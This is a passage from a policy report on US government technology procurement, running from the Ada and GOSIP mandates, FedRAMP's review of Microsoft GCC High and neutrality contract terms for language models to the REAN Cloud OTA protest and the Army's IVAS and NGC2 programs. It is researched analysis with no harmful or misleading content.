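Weapons, by contrast, had few commercial counterparts, and the Pentagon had built up nearly 50 million lines of Ada in weapons and other mission-critical systems. The committee judged that Ada produced better software for such systems at a lower lifetime cost, although it acknowledged that the data were incomplete and that it had relied partly on expert opinion. Its members included representatives of two companies that sold Ada products. It recommended keeping the requirement for warfighting software, dropping it elsewhere,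 and spending about $15 million a year on support for the language. If the Pentagon would not pay for that support, the committee recommended dropping the requirement entirely. The Pentagon was then planning to cut its support from $10 million a year to almost nothing by the end of 1997.

The Defense Department dropped its Ada requirement in April 1997. Assistant Secretary Paige (1997), in *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, told the services to choose languages on engineering grounds, such as lifetime cost, risk and the ability to work with other systems. They were still expected to consider Ada, but didn't need a waiver to choose another language. The change went further than the committee had advised because it also applied to weapons.

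Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* (1996) had described the Ada mandate as "longstanding often unpopular", so its end was probably welcome. A marketing executive at Rational, one of the two largest Ada suppliers, told Keller, a trade reporter covering the decision, that ending the mandate could help Ada because many engineers resented the language for being compulsory.

The number of languages in Pentagon systems fell during these years. The committee could not tell how much the mandate had contributed, because the industry was also standardizing and C had spread without official approval. But millions of lines of Ada remained, with no quick or cheap way to translate them. The Pentagon had wanted to stop depending on individual developers, but it now depended on a small Ada tools industry that might not survive without its money. After a series of mergers, two suppliers dominated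 that industry.

### GOSIP

In the 1980s, computers from different manufacturers often could not exchange data. They needed shared protocols, the rules machines follow to communicate. The two main candidates were Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols that international standards bodies were developing, and TCP/IP, the internet protocols, which many government networks already used.

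The US government chose OSI, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal technical standards, published the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) to specify the version agencies should buy. According to NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), agencies had to include the OSI protocols it specified in contracts for network products from August 15, 1990. NIST wanted to let different makers' computers work together, encourage companies to develop OSI products, and reduce costs by giving agencies more suppliers.

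The rule was strict on paper. An agency head could waive it only if compliance would harm the agency's mission or cause a major financial loss that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. The agency then had to send its decision to NIST, notify two congressional committees and publish a notice.

But agencies could keep using TCP/IP without a waiver. NIST allowed them to buy other network products in addition to GOSIP ones "for the indefinite future", including products that used proprietary protocols. An agency could therefore satisfy the rule by buying equipment that supported OSI, and still run its network on TCP/IP.

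Many network administrators seem to have kept using TCP/IP despite GOSIP. Purvy (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, quoted a historical account of how administrators resisted the policy by pointing out that it covered only procurement. They could therefore go on using TCP/IP products, which they knew better and could get more easily. This evidence is secondhand, but it fits the wording of the rule and the state of the market. When NIST organized a panel to review the policy, it acknowledged that fewer commercial products were available for OSI than for the internet protocols.

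A network standard is also harder to impose than a programming language. A team can write a good Ada program whatever language other teams use, but a protocol is useful only for reaching others who have it. An office that moved to OSI alone would have paid for the change and found few people to communicate with. To avoid this, the government would have had to move much of its traffic at about the same time, which a purchasing rule could not accomplish.

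The panel reported in May 1994 that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1994), it advised agencies to consider their existing equipment, their costs and the products on the market, as well as whether a protocol was an official standard. That September, NIST proposed to end the requirement. In *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, Medin (1994) forwarded the proposal to networking colleagues and urged them to write in support, because "special interests" would write in to oppose it.

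In 1995 the secretary of commerce approved an end to the GOSIP requirement, which had been in force for less than five years. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) replaced it with a general recommendation to buy products based on open standards, including those of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet protocols. The government still got much of what it had wanted, since computers from different makers could communicate, but they used the protocols it had tried to replace.

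### FedRAMP

A cloud service normally needs approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before a federal agency stores its data there. The General Services Administration runs the program, which the Obama administration created after telling agencies in 2011 to move to the cloud where they could do so securely. Each agency had previously reviewed every service for itself, and FedRAMP was supposed to let them all rely on one review.

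On what became the usual path, a company first found a sponsor, an agency that wanted its service and would review it. The company then hired an accredited firm to assess the service against federal security standards. The agency examined the results and, if satisfied, signed its own authorization to operate. FedRAMP's staff then checked the whole package, and once they approved it, other agencies could reuse the work. The process often took a year or more and could cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions.

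The need for a sponsor favored companies that already sold to the government. A newcomer needed a customer to get approval, but unapproved companies had trouble winning customers. Large companies could also absorb the cost more easily and had staff who knew the process.

Agencies could use a service while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. In 2026, ProPublica showed how much this can matter by investigating Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of its office software for sensitive government data. The reporters used internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

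The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. When the package reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams of how data moved through the system and where it was encrypted. Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. Microsoft said that providing it for every service was too hard, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. They never got the detail they wanted, even for email. According to one former reviewer, two firms that Microsoft had hired to assess GCC High told FedRAMP privately that they could not get complete information either.

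In October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the review of Microsoft's GCC High and told the company it would have to start again. Other agencies had already adopted the product. Defense contractors had too, because the Pentagon required their cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft. ProPublica points out that her department could not easily have stopped using the product, and that she would have been the official responsible if hackers had broken into it.

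A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team got through only two of the many services in the package and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a report on its deficiencies. The team explained why in its internal summary: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H."

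Microsoft disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. It also said that FedRAMP never passed on the reviewers' final criticism. Kratos, one of the two assessment firms, denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) replied to the investigation in *Built on Trust*, calling the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer added that conditions for fixing remaining problems are a normal part of FedRAMP approvals. ProPublica agrees that such conditions are common but found it unusual for FedRAMP to approve a product its reviewers knew so little about.

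The internal summary is strong evidence that existing use affected the decision. It does not show that GCC High was insecure, since the reviewers complained that they could not tell. By late 2024 the decision may have been reasonable, because a refusal would have disrupted several agencies and their contractors and might have moved them to something no safer. But FedRAMP existed to judge security, and this decision was based on the disruption of switching. A refusal would have caused much less disruption if FedRAMP had finished its review before the Justice Department deployed the product.

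In March 2025 the office launched a reform called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with automated evidence that security measures are working. It also lets companies apply without a sponsor, which FedRAMP first allowed for services with low-risk data. That August the office gave priority to AI services, mainly chatbots that federal employees would use routinely. New AI companies therefore face a lower barrier than cloud companies did a few years earlier, but the priority helps established chatbot makers most, since they already have products that many federal employees could use.

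Faster approval makes it less likely that a product will spread before its review ends, but the review may be less thorough. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP has roughly two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade, yet is approving services at a record pace. People who have worked there described it as little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that the program has stronger oversight than it had in 2020, and that its role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". That leaves more of the decision to the agencies, many of which lack the staff for a thorough review, according to ProPublica.

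### Neutrality terms for language models

FedRAMP covers the security of a service, including who can reach its data. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump issued in July 2025, sets rules for what AI models write. It requires that any large language model an agency buys follow two principles. The model must be "truth-seeking", meaning that it answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. These terms are separate from the "any lawful use" terms in some Pentagon agreements, which concern what the government may do with a model.

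The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, explained how to apply the order that December. OMB director Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to ask every vendor for at least:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the product and what risks it found;
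- guides or other help for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Depending on how it plans to use the model, an agency can ask for more, such as the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers, the results of bias tests, or a list of changes made to comply with another government's regulations. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

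OMB set no test or passing score. Each agency decides whether it has enough information and whether the model complies. The contract should make compliance a condition of payment, so that the agency can terminate it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to contracting officers, turns those principles into contract terms. Its standard clause requires the contractor to test for bias using government-approved question sets and to recheck the system every year. Where feasible, the tests include "prompt pairs". A tester might request a speech in favor of a tax cut and another in favor of a tax increase, then compare how readily and how well the model writes them. If the department finds a violation, the contractor has a set period to correct it at its own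 expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, stop using parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation or end the contract.

The clause is stricter than the order in one way. The order forbids developers to encode ideology intentionally, while the clause also requires that the model's default answers not "promote or disadvantage" any party, ideology or viewpoint. A company could break that rule unintentionally if its model had picked up a slant from its training data. The two principles can also conflict. If a political movement holds a false belief about vaccines, an accurate answer disadvantages its viewpoint. The clause does not state which principle takes priority, so the contracting officer may have to decide.

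The Pentagon issued guidance on October 20, 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their procurement policies. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the guidance treats compliance with the White House rules as mandatory. Its three templates are a form for choosing how much information to request, wording for solicitations and wording for contracts, and offices can adapt them to the risk of each purchase. OMB's rules do not bind national security systems, which include intelligence systems and many military ones, but OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there where practicable.

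Supporters of the rules see them as a matter of trust. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that Vought presented the memo in those terms. They have a reasonable case, since a slanted model could influence the work of thousands of employees who don't notice the slant, and a buyer is entitled to ask how a product behaves. The rules also apply only to what the government buys, not to what companies sell to anyone else.

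Critics reply that a government can't enforce neutrality without deciding what counts as ideology, and that companies may adjust their models to please whoever is in power. The order's wording partly supports them, because its only example of an "ideological dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion. Vought left that example out when he restated the principle for agencies. In practice his memo mostly requires disclosure, which is how the law firm Crowell & Moring describes it in its advice to contractors, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The firm still warns vendors to read the new clauses carefully, because a breach could lead to contract termination or legal liability.

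Many agencies get their models through a reseller or as part of a larger software product, and Vought acknowledged that the information available in these cases depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. An office that orders a chatbot from a reseller's catalogue may therefore know less about it than one that deals directly with the developer, although the same principles apply to both.

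Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend the contract. By then staff may rely on the model, so the agency would have less bargaining power than at the original award. OMB's memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the director extends it.

### Why some rules held

Ada lasted longest in weapons software, where the Pentagon was the main customer and there were few commercial alternatives. In office software and networking, Ada and GOSIP competed with products that were improving quickly and that most other buyers preferred. Stricter enforcement might have kept them in use longer in those fields, but would probably have left agencies with worse tools. FedRAMP was easier to impose because it did not require agencies to choose an unpopular technology. Companies could sell their existing cloud services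 with changes and paperwork, and the size of the federal market gave them a reason to do so.

A rule also had to affect what people did every day. A contractor that wrote a weapon's software in Ada delivered Ada code, which the Pentagon then had to maintain for decades, but an agency could fully comply with GOSIP by buying the equipment and never sending a message over it. By this measure, the disclosure part of the neutrality rules should last as long as the White House wants it to, since leading developers already publish most of the documents. Those documents do not guarantee neutral answers, however, just as buying GOSIP equipment did not guarantee that an agency would run an OSI network.

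Enforcement depends on whether an official can refuse a product. Cabral and Greenstein argued that a buyer gets lower bids only if suppliers believe it will switch even when switching hurts it, and a standard works in much the same way. FedRAMP could have turned down GCC High with little disruption in early 2020, but by late 2024 its staff thought that the agencies using the product could not do without it. An agency that finds a political slant in its chatbot will face the same choice. It can enforce the neutrality clause while twenty people are trying the product, but perhaps not once the whole department uses it.

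## The REAN Cloud protest: when a prototype may go to production without competition

In 2018, a dispute over moving old military software to the cloud tested when the Pentagon may put a successful prototype into production without a new competition. The main record is *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), a ruling by GAO, the federal audit agency that also decides companies' protests against federal awards.

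### From six applications to $950 million

In January 2017 an incident damaged servers that supported the US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. The command then looked into moving its software to a commercial cloud, but much of the code was too old to transfer automatically. No other Pentagon office it contacted had a solution, so it went to the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), which the Pentagon had set up in California to bring in commercial technology faster.

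DIUx combined the command's needs with those of two other defense offices in one announcement, which it posted for less than two weeks in March. Twenty-one companies responded with short descriptions of their solutions. Evaluators compared each description with the announcement, but not with the other descriptions. They invited five companies to give presentations, then asked two, including REAN Cloud of Virginia, for prototype proposals. Oracle, the software company that later protested, had not responded to the announcement.

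In May the Army, acting for DIUx, signed a six-month prototype agreement with REAN for about $2.4 million. REAN was to move up to six applications to Amazon's cloud. In August the Army added work on "enclaves", groups of applications that depend on one another, and raised the value to $9.0 million. In November the command concluded that REAN had met the requirements, although the enclave work was still under way.

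The government estimated that production would cost $116.8 million. But in January 2018, officials agreed on a ceiling of $950 million, because other defense offices were interested and the Pentagon wanted to move to the cloud faster. The Army signed the production agreement on February 1 without a new competition and placed a first order for $14.1 million the next day. Other defense offices could order through the same agreement.

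The Army's public notice mistakenly gave the ceiling as $950,000. Oracle protested eight days after the notice appeared. By early March, senior Pentagon officials had restricted the agreement to the Transportation Command and told the Army to spend no more than $65 million through it. On May 31 GAO ruled for Oracle and recommended that the Army terminate the agreement. FedScoop's *From $1B to nothing* reported that REAN would probably get nothing.

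### What the Army got wrong

Oracle argued that REAN's work was an ordinary commercial service, not a prototype. GAO rejected this argument, partly because neither side could name a defense office that had already carried out a similar automated migration. But GAO found that the production award did not meet two conditions in the law.

The law allowed the Army to skip competition only if the prototype agreement itself provided for follow-on production, and REAN's agreement did not mention it. The Army pointed to DIUx's general invitation to companies, which listed "possible follow-on production" among the benefits of working with the Pentagon. GAO answered that the invitation was not an agreement. The Army also said it had not planned for production when it signed the agreement because it was "too early in the process".

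REAN also had to have completed the prototype project. The Army argued that only the original work on applications counted, since that was what it wanted to put into production. GAO disagreed because the Army had made the enclaves part of the project, and that work was unfinished.

The poor public notice also gave Oracle the right to protest. A company that did not compete usually has trouble challenging the result. But in its announcement, DIUx asked for features such as geospatial services, which the Transportation Command did not want, and did not say that a production award would follow. GAO therefore accepted that Oracle might have competed if the announcement had described the purchase properly.

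### The law since 2018

Congress has amended the law several times since the award. The current text is section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*.

| Year | Main changes to follow-on production |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Extended the approval rules for expensive prototypes to production awards; let one successful project in a consortium (a group of companies under one agreement) go to production before the others finish |
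| 2022 | Allowed production without competition even if the request for proposals did not mention it; set a separate approval rule for production awards above $100 million |
| 2023 | Made clear that production awards need not meet the participation and cost-sharing conditions again |
| 2024 | Allowed production awards separate from the prototype agreement; defined follow-on production to include sustaining a product and expanding its use |

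Suppose the Army wants a $3 million prototype of the program that ranks intelligence reports, and may later spend $150 million on production. It has to choose the company through competitive procedures and meet one of four conditions for using a prototype OTA. For example, it can give a significant role to a "nontraditional" contractor, broadly one that does not usually do defense work, or cover at least a third of the cost with money from outside the federal government.

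When the agreed work is done, the Army determines that the company has completed the prototype successfully. Because production will cost more than $100 million, a senior official, such as the Army's acquisition executive, must also state in writing that the Army has met the legal conditions and that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives. The official notifies the congressional defense committees when the Army makes the production award, which can be another OTA or a standard contract under the FAR.

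It is less clear whether the prototype agreement still has to mention production. The 2022 amendment would not by itself have saved the REAN award, because it concerns the request for proposals, and GAO had objected to a gap in the agreement. The 2024 amendment seems to go further by allowing separate awards. But the approval rule for awards above $100 million still refers to a prototype agreement "that provided for" production. A careful official would therefore include a production clause in the agreement, since it takes almost no effort to write.

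A prototype must still be completed before it moves to production, so an agency can repeat the problem in the REAN case if it adds work to a prototype and starts production before that work is done. It can avoid this by putting the extra work in a separate agreement.

Oversight of the most expensive awards is looser than it was just after the REAN case. Under the 2018 amendment, a production award above $500 million needed a decision by an under secretary of defense and 30 days' advance notice to Congress. Now the military service's own acquisition executive can approve it, and Congress need only be notified at the time. The law also does not limit the size of production relative to the prototype or require operational testing as a condition of the award.

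The December 2025 defense act did not change these conditions. According to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, which shows the law as of September 2026, the act corrected only the spelling of an official's title. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, reported that the final bill had dropped a proposed expansion of OTA authority. But according to LexBlog, the act made it easier, outside the OTA statute, to award follow-on production contracts to a single source after a competitive first contract.

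### Why a small competition can decide a large award

The ceiling on REAN's production agreement was almost 400 times the prototype's original value. A company could sensibly pass up a $2.4 million project but compete for one worth up to $950 million.

The 2022 amendment lets agencies leave production out of the request for proposals. This weakens one of the main defenses of follow-on production, which is that suppliers have already competed. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, suppliers cut their opening prices only because they expect later sales, so they are less likely to offer such discounts when the request doesn't mention production.

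During the prototype, the winner also learns which of the office's applications are fragile and whom to ask about them, so it might win a second competition anyway. Skipping that competition saves time, but the agency never learns whether a rival would have offered a better price.

An agency can preserve more competition by paying for several prototypes. In September 2023 the Space Force awarded prototype OTAs to four teams working on command-and-control software for missile warning satellites, with a production award planned for 2028. The Space Force can then choose among products it has tried, which may give it better evidence than the written proposals in an ordinary competition.

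The REAN case is weak evidence of lock-in. The $950 million was a ceiling, the Army had ordered only about $14 million of work, and GAO recommended ending the agreement four months after the Army signed it. The case shows how an agency could choose a supplier for many offices through one small competition. We don't know whether those offices would later have found REAN hard to replace.

### Who can challenge an award

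GAO generally does not review how an agency chose a company for an OTA, but it will consider whether the agency had the legal authority to use one. Oracle's protest raised that question. The protester must also have a direct economic interest in the outcome.

The other main forum is the US Court of Federal Claims, which can hear protests connected with a federal "procurement". Its judges disagree about when an OTA counts as a procurement.

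In July 2024, in *Independent Rough Terrain Center*, a judge agreed to hear a protest over follow-on production of vehicles that lift shipping containers. The legal news site Mondaq reported that the court had not decided the question before. According to PubKGroup, a government contracting publication, the judge reasoned that the government acquires goods through a production agreement but does not own the prototype that comes before it.

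A U.S. Court of Federal Claims judge went further in February 2025, in a protest Raytheon had filed the previous November over its exclusion from a prototype program for intercepting missiles. The opinion called the court the "de facto forum" for protests over military OTAs, with perhaps a few exceptions. Raytheon won on jurisdiction but lost the case that June, so Northrop Grumman kept the $650 million agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northrop Grumman, US Defeat Raytheon’s Missile System Protest* (2025).

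In the same month another judge, Richard Hertling, took a narrower view in *Telesto Group v. United States*. He held that jurisdiction depends on the stage an OTA has reached, and that the court has none during the prototype phase. Arnold & Porter's *Court of Federal Claims Specifies “Jurisdictional Blackout” During OT Prototype Phase* (2025) quotes him admitting that there is "no present definitive answer" to the question. Morrison Foerster's *Blue Water, Murky Seas*, from November 2026, reports that another judge has since accepted jurisdiction over some OTA protests, which the firm calls the court's broadest claim of jurisdiction yet.

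A company therefore has a better chance of a hearing if it objects to a production award than if it objects to a prototype award. But the prototype competition may be the only one, and by the time the company has a clearer right to protest, its rival may have been working with the office for months.

*Saving Other Transaction Agreements from Bid Protest Review* (2024), a law journal article, argues against more court review of these agreements so that they stay flexible. It recommends that Congress settle the matter by defining "procurement" in the law that governs the court's jurisdiction. Protests take time, and the chance of one may push agencies back toward the formal procedures that OTAs are meant to avoid. But without protests, a losing company would have few ways to make an agency show that it met the conditions for skipping competition. In the REAN case, the Pentagon began to cut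 the deal back only after Oracle protested.

### What the spending figures leave out

The Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototype OTAs and $2 billion to production OTAs in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The combined total in fiscal 2016 was $1.8 billion. Spending is likely to keep growing because Defense Secretary Hegseth made OTAs the default for programs on the software acquisition pathway in March 2025.

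These figures don't show that few prototypes reach production, because production spending in one year may come from prototypes that began several years earlier. A successful prototype can also move to a standard contract, and the Pentagon has no systematic record of those moves. When it asked its offices to list them by hand for fiscal 2023, they reported 48 such contracts. GAO checked and found that only 7 were standard contracts that followed a successful prototype, and that most of the others were OTAs.

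The auditors also looked at 18 weapon development efforts that used prototype OTAs:

| Plan for delivering the weapon | Efforts |
|---|---|
| Standard FAR contracts, without the follow-on authority | 10 |
| Follow-on authority, with either an OTA or a FAR contract | 2 |
| Further prototype OTAs only | 2 |
| Undecided, or canceled before production | 4 |

Officials often preferred standard contracts for production because these gave them more information about a supplier's costs and a clear right to terminate. One official who had signed a production OTA thought the government would have negotiated a better deal under the FAR. So a prototype agreement doesn't commit an agency to using an OTA for production. The agreement may still favor the prototype's maker, since the agency can also award a standard contract without competition.

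The sample is weak evidence about AI because GAO drew it from air and missile defense, long-range artillery and missiles, and space systems. Officials told GAO that the follow-on authority suits small software projects better than large weapons, which often need more development after the prototype. Many of the largest production OTAs were for software, information technology or modified commercial products, including the Army's augmented-reality headset from Microsoft. AI purchases, such as the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements with leading AI companies, may therefore be more likely than the weapons in the sample to go to production without a new competition.

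Because of the missing records, nobody can currently say what share of prototype OTAs lead to production, how often the original maker gets the work, or how often a rival has a chance to compete for it. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether OTAs create more dependence on a supplier than standard contracts do. GAO recommended that the Pentagon track standard contracts awarded under the follow-on authority, and the Pentagon agreed. That would fill only part of the gap, because 10 of the 18 sampled efforts planned to use standard contracts without that authority, which the new records would not include.

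### Speed and access for new companies

The main arguments for OTAs are that they are faster and that they open defense work to companies that avoid ordinary defense contracts. Space Force officials said that oral presentations and a simpler selection process cut two to three months from an expected five. Another official told the auditors that companies typically took one to two months to submit proposals for an OTA, compared with three to six for a standard contract. When an AI product changes every few months, the time saved could determine whether the Pentagon gets a current version.

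These are officials' own estimates. Awarding the OTAs in the sample took between about 1 and 16 months. The Pentagon's guide calls it a myth that OTAs are always faster, because the two sides may have to negotiate every term.

Another real benefit is access to companies that usually sell to businesses. Such a company may not have the accounting system that some standard contracts require, and may not want to build one for a single customer. In four consortia that GAO examined, 80 to 85 percent of the members were nontraditional contractors, and these contractors led roughly 50 to 60 percent of the projects. In the 18 weapon efforts, however, they mostly worked as subcontractors to established companies such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon.

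Large, established companies can also count as "nontraditional." The Pentagon classified Microsoft as nontraditional while committing $1.7 billion to it through OTAs between fiscal 2021 and 2024. About 94 percent of OTA money over that period went to agreements that reported significant participation by a nontraditional contractor, but the Pentagon does not know how much of that money those contractors received. The December 2025 defense act may let more large companies remain nontraditional. According to *How Billion-Dollar Companies May Benefit From One Defense Bill Provision* (2026), a company with billions of dollars in Pentagon contracts can still qualify if certain research and bidding costs stay below $1.1 million.

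## Two Army prototypes whose problems surfaced after award

In the REAN case, the Army had not met the legal conditions for follow-on production. The contract for its augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), stood, but the headset itself had problems. The Army signed a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion about a year before a field test in which the headset gave most soldiers headaches, nausea or other symptoms. Problems surfaced much sooner with the Army's newer battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). An internal security memo rated a prototype "very high risk" seven weeks after the first award.

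IVAS is mainly display hardware, so it is weak evidence about AI, but its contract history is useful because it runs from a prototype through production to a change of supplier. NGC2 is more relevant because it brings AI programs and battlefield data together on one network.

### IVAS: production before the field test

The headset shows maps, the positions of other soldiers and night-vision images in front of the wearer's eyes. In November 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a prototype OTA worth about $480 million to adapt its commercial headset, the HoloLens. In March 2021 the Army signed a production OTA with Microsoft, without a new competition, for up to 120,000 headsets over ten years.

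The Army managed the purchase as a middle-tier effort, so independent operational testing was not automatic, but DOT&E oversaw the headset anyway.

Soldiers had tried successive versions of the headset during the prototype stage, but an April 2022 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that program officials had never defined how much user acceptance it needed. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use. That figure was the agreement's full ceiling, so it was the largest possible loss rather than a likely one.

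The operational test took place in May and June 2022. According to DOT&E's annual report for that fiscal year, most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as eyestrain, dizziness or nausea. On a live-fire range, soldiers using the headset hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly than with their existing equipment. Bloomberg, which saw a summary of the results, reported that more than 80 percent of the soldiers who felt discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours. The Army replied that the headset had met most of its evaluation criteria and said it would adjust the schedule to fix the rest.

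By then the Army had ordered about 5,000 headsets for roughly $370 million, and it began accepting them that September. It had asked for about $400 million for fiscal 2023 to buy up to 6,900 more, but Congress refused and let it spend $40 million on developing a better version instead. Microsoft then made the headset slimmer and gave it a flip-up display. Two squads tried prototypes of the new version in August 2023, and the Army reported that it was more reliable and worked better in low light.

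Microsoft left the program before producing them in large numbers. In February 2025 it announced that Anduril, which makes military drones and software, would take over the program, and the Army approved the transfer that spring. The Army also paid more than one company to develop a successor to IVAS. Anduril signed a $159 million deal for an initial prototyping period, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025). A start-up called Rivet won an award of about $195 million.

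The Army stayed with Microsoft for more than two years after the failed test, but it is hard to call this lock-in. Soldiers still had their old night-vision goggles, and no unit had reorganized its work around the new headset. The production agreement also did not guarantee large sales. The Pentagon committed $1.7 billion in OTA money to Microsoft between fiscal 2021 and 2024. Even if all of it went to the headset, that would be less than a tenth of the agreement's ceiling.

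### NGC2: two teams, two divisions

Army units have traditionally used separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace, which often can't exchange data. NGC2 is supposed to put all that information on one network. It has four layers: transport (radios and satellite links), infrastructure (computers and servers), data, and applications. The applications help with tasks such as planning, flying drones and tracking friendly forces, and some use AI.

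The Army tested the idea with an armored division in March 2025. That July it signed a prototype OTA with a team led by Anduril (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). The agreement was worth about $100 million, and Anduril's partners included Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. The team worked with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado.

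On September 2 the Army announced a second award, to a team led by Lockheed Martin that worked with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. The two designs differed most in the data layer, which Anduril's team built from scratch, while Lockheed's team started from a network the Army had already modernized. The Army was therefore paying for two working alternatives, much as the Space Force did with its missile-warning software. With IVAS, the Army had only Microsoft's headset under contract when the operational test went badly.

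### The security memo

Three days after the Lockheed announcement, Gabriele Chiulli signed a memo about the version Anduril's team was building. Chiulli was the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer and the prototype's authorizing official, the person who decides whether the Army can accept a system's security risk. Breaking Defense obtained the memo and reported on it a few weeks later.

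Chiulli found three main faults:

- **User access.** Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance and whether or not they needed the information.
- **Logging.** The system kept no record of what users did.
- **Unvetted applications.** The platform ran programs from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three more were under review, each with over 200 vulnerabilities still to assess.

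These faults made each other worse. A supply clerk with an account could in principle have read classified intelligence files, and nobody could have confirmed it afterward. An intruder who got in through a flawed application might have done the same. Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the system as very high risk, given the likelihood of an adversary gaining "persistent undetectable access."

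The memo also criticized how the Army was running the project. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's remark that there "seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

The prototype looked much better in a firing exercise that Anduril described on September 30. Soldiers fired 26 live artillery missions with NGC2 alongside crews using the older system, and Anduril said the NGC2 crews were much faster. The two accounts can both be accurate, because a firing exercise can show whether data reaches a gun quickly but would give observers no reason to notice that unauthorized people could also read it.

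### How the Army and the companies replied

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir's response addressed only its own platform, in which it said no one had found vulnerabilities. Many of the specific flaws in the memo were in other companies' applications. Palantir's shares fell 7.5 percent on the day Reuters reported the story.

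Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, defended both the memo and the program. In a statement in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), he described the memo as part of a process for "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities". A month after the memo, he told Stone that the companies had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

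Later reporting suggests the Army changed how it admits software. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment. The Army has excluded companies that could not meet its security requirements, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defenses alongside the field tests. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and automatically quarantined it.

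These measures directly address the unvetted applications, and the monitoring at least partly addresses the complaint that nobody could see what was happening on the system. The account leaves out how NGC2 now limits what each user can read, which was the most basic of the three faults. It also relies on Army officials, who have a stake in the program. The Army's claim to have fixed the early faults is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

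### Choosing one data layer

In March 2026, six months after the memo, the Army signed an enterprise agreement for Anduril's software, hardware and services, worth up to $20 billion over ten years. Bloomberg Government's *US Army Awards Anduril Contract Worth as Much as $20 billion* (2026) quotes Gabe Chiulli, a Pentagon technology chief who apparently also signed the memo, on the need to acquire software quickly. The quotation isn't about NGC2, so it doesn't show whether the faults had been fixed.

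On June 22 the Army chose Anduril to lead the data layer for the whole network, using Anduril's Lattice software, Palantir's Foundry and a platform from a smaller company, Raft. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that the Army made the award under the enterprise agreement and gave no price. The Army therefore seems to have moved beyond the prototype by ordering on an existing contract rather than through the follow-on production authority it used for IVAS.

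Lockheed lost the contest over the data layer but still leads the 25th Infantry Division's network as a whole. However, that division now has to adopt the common components too.

The Army had more evidence for this choice than when it put the headset into production. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) cites ten months of feedback from the two divisions. That May, the 4th Infantry Division had used its version across two large training areas in Colorado, under simulated cyber and electronic attack. The 25th had connected sensors and artillery systems across Hawaii, the mainland United States and the Philippines. But the announcement gives no scores for the two designs, so readers can't tell how close the contest was or how much security counted.

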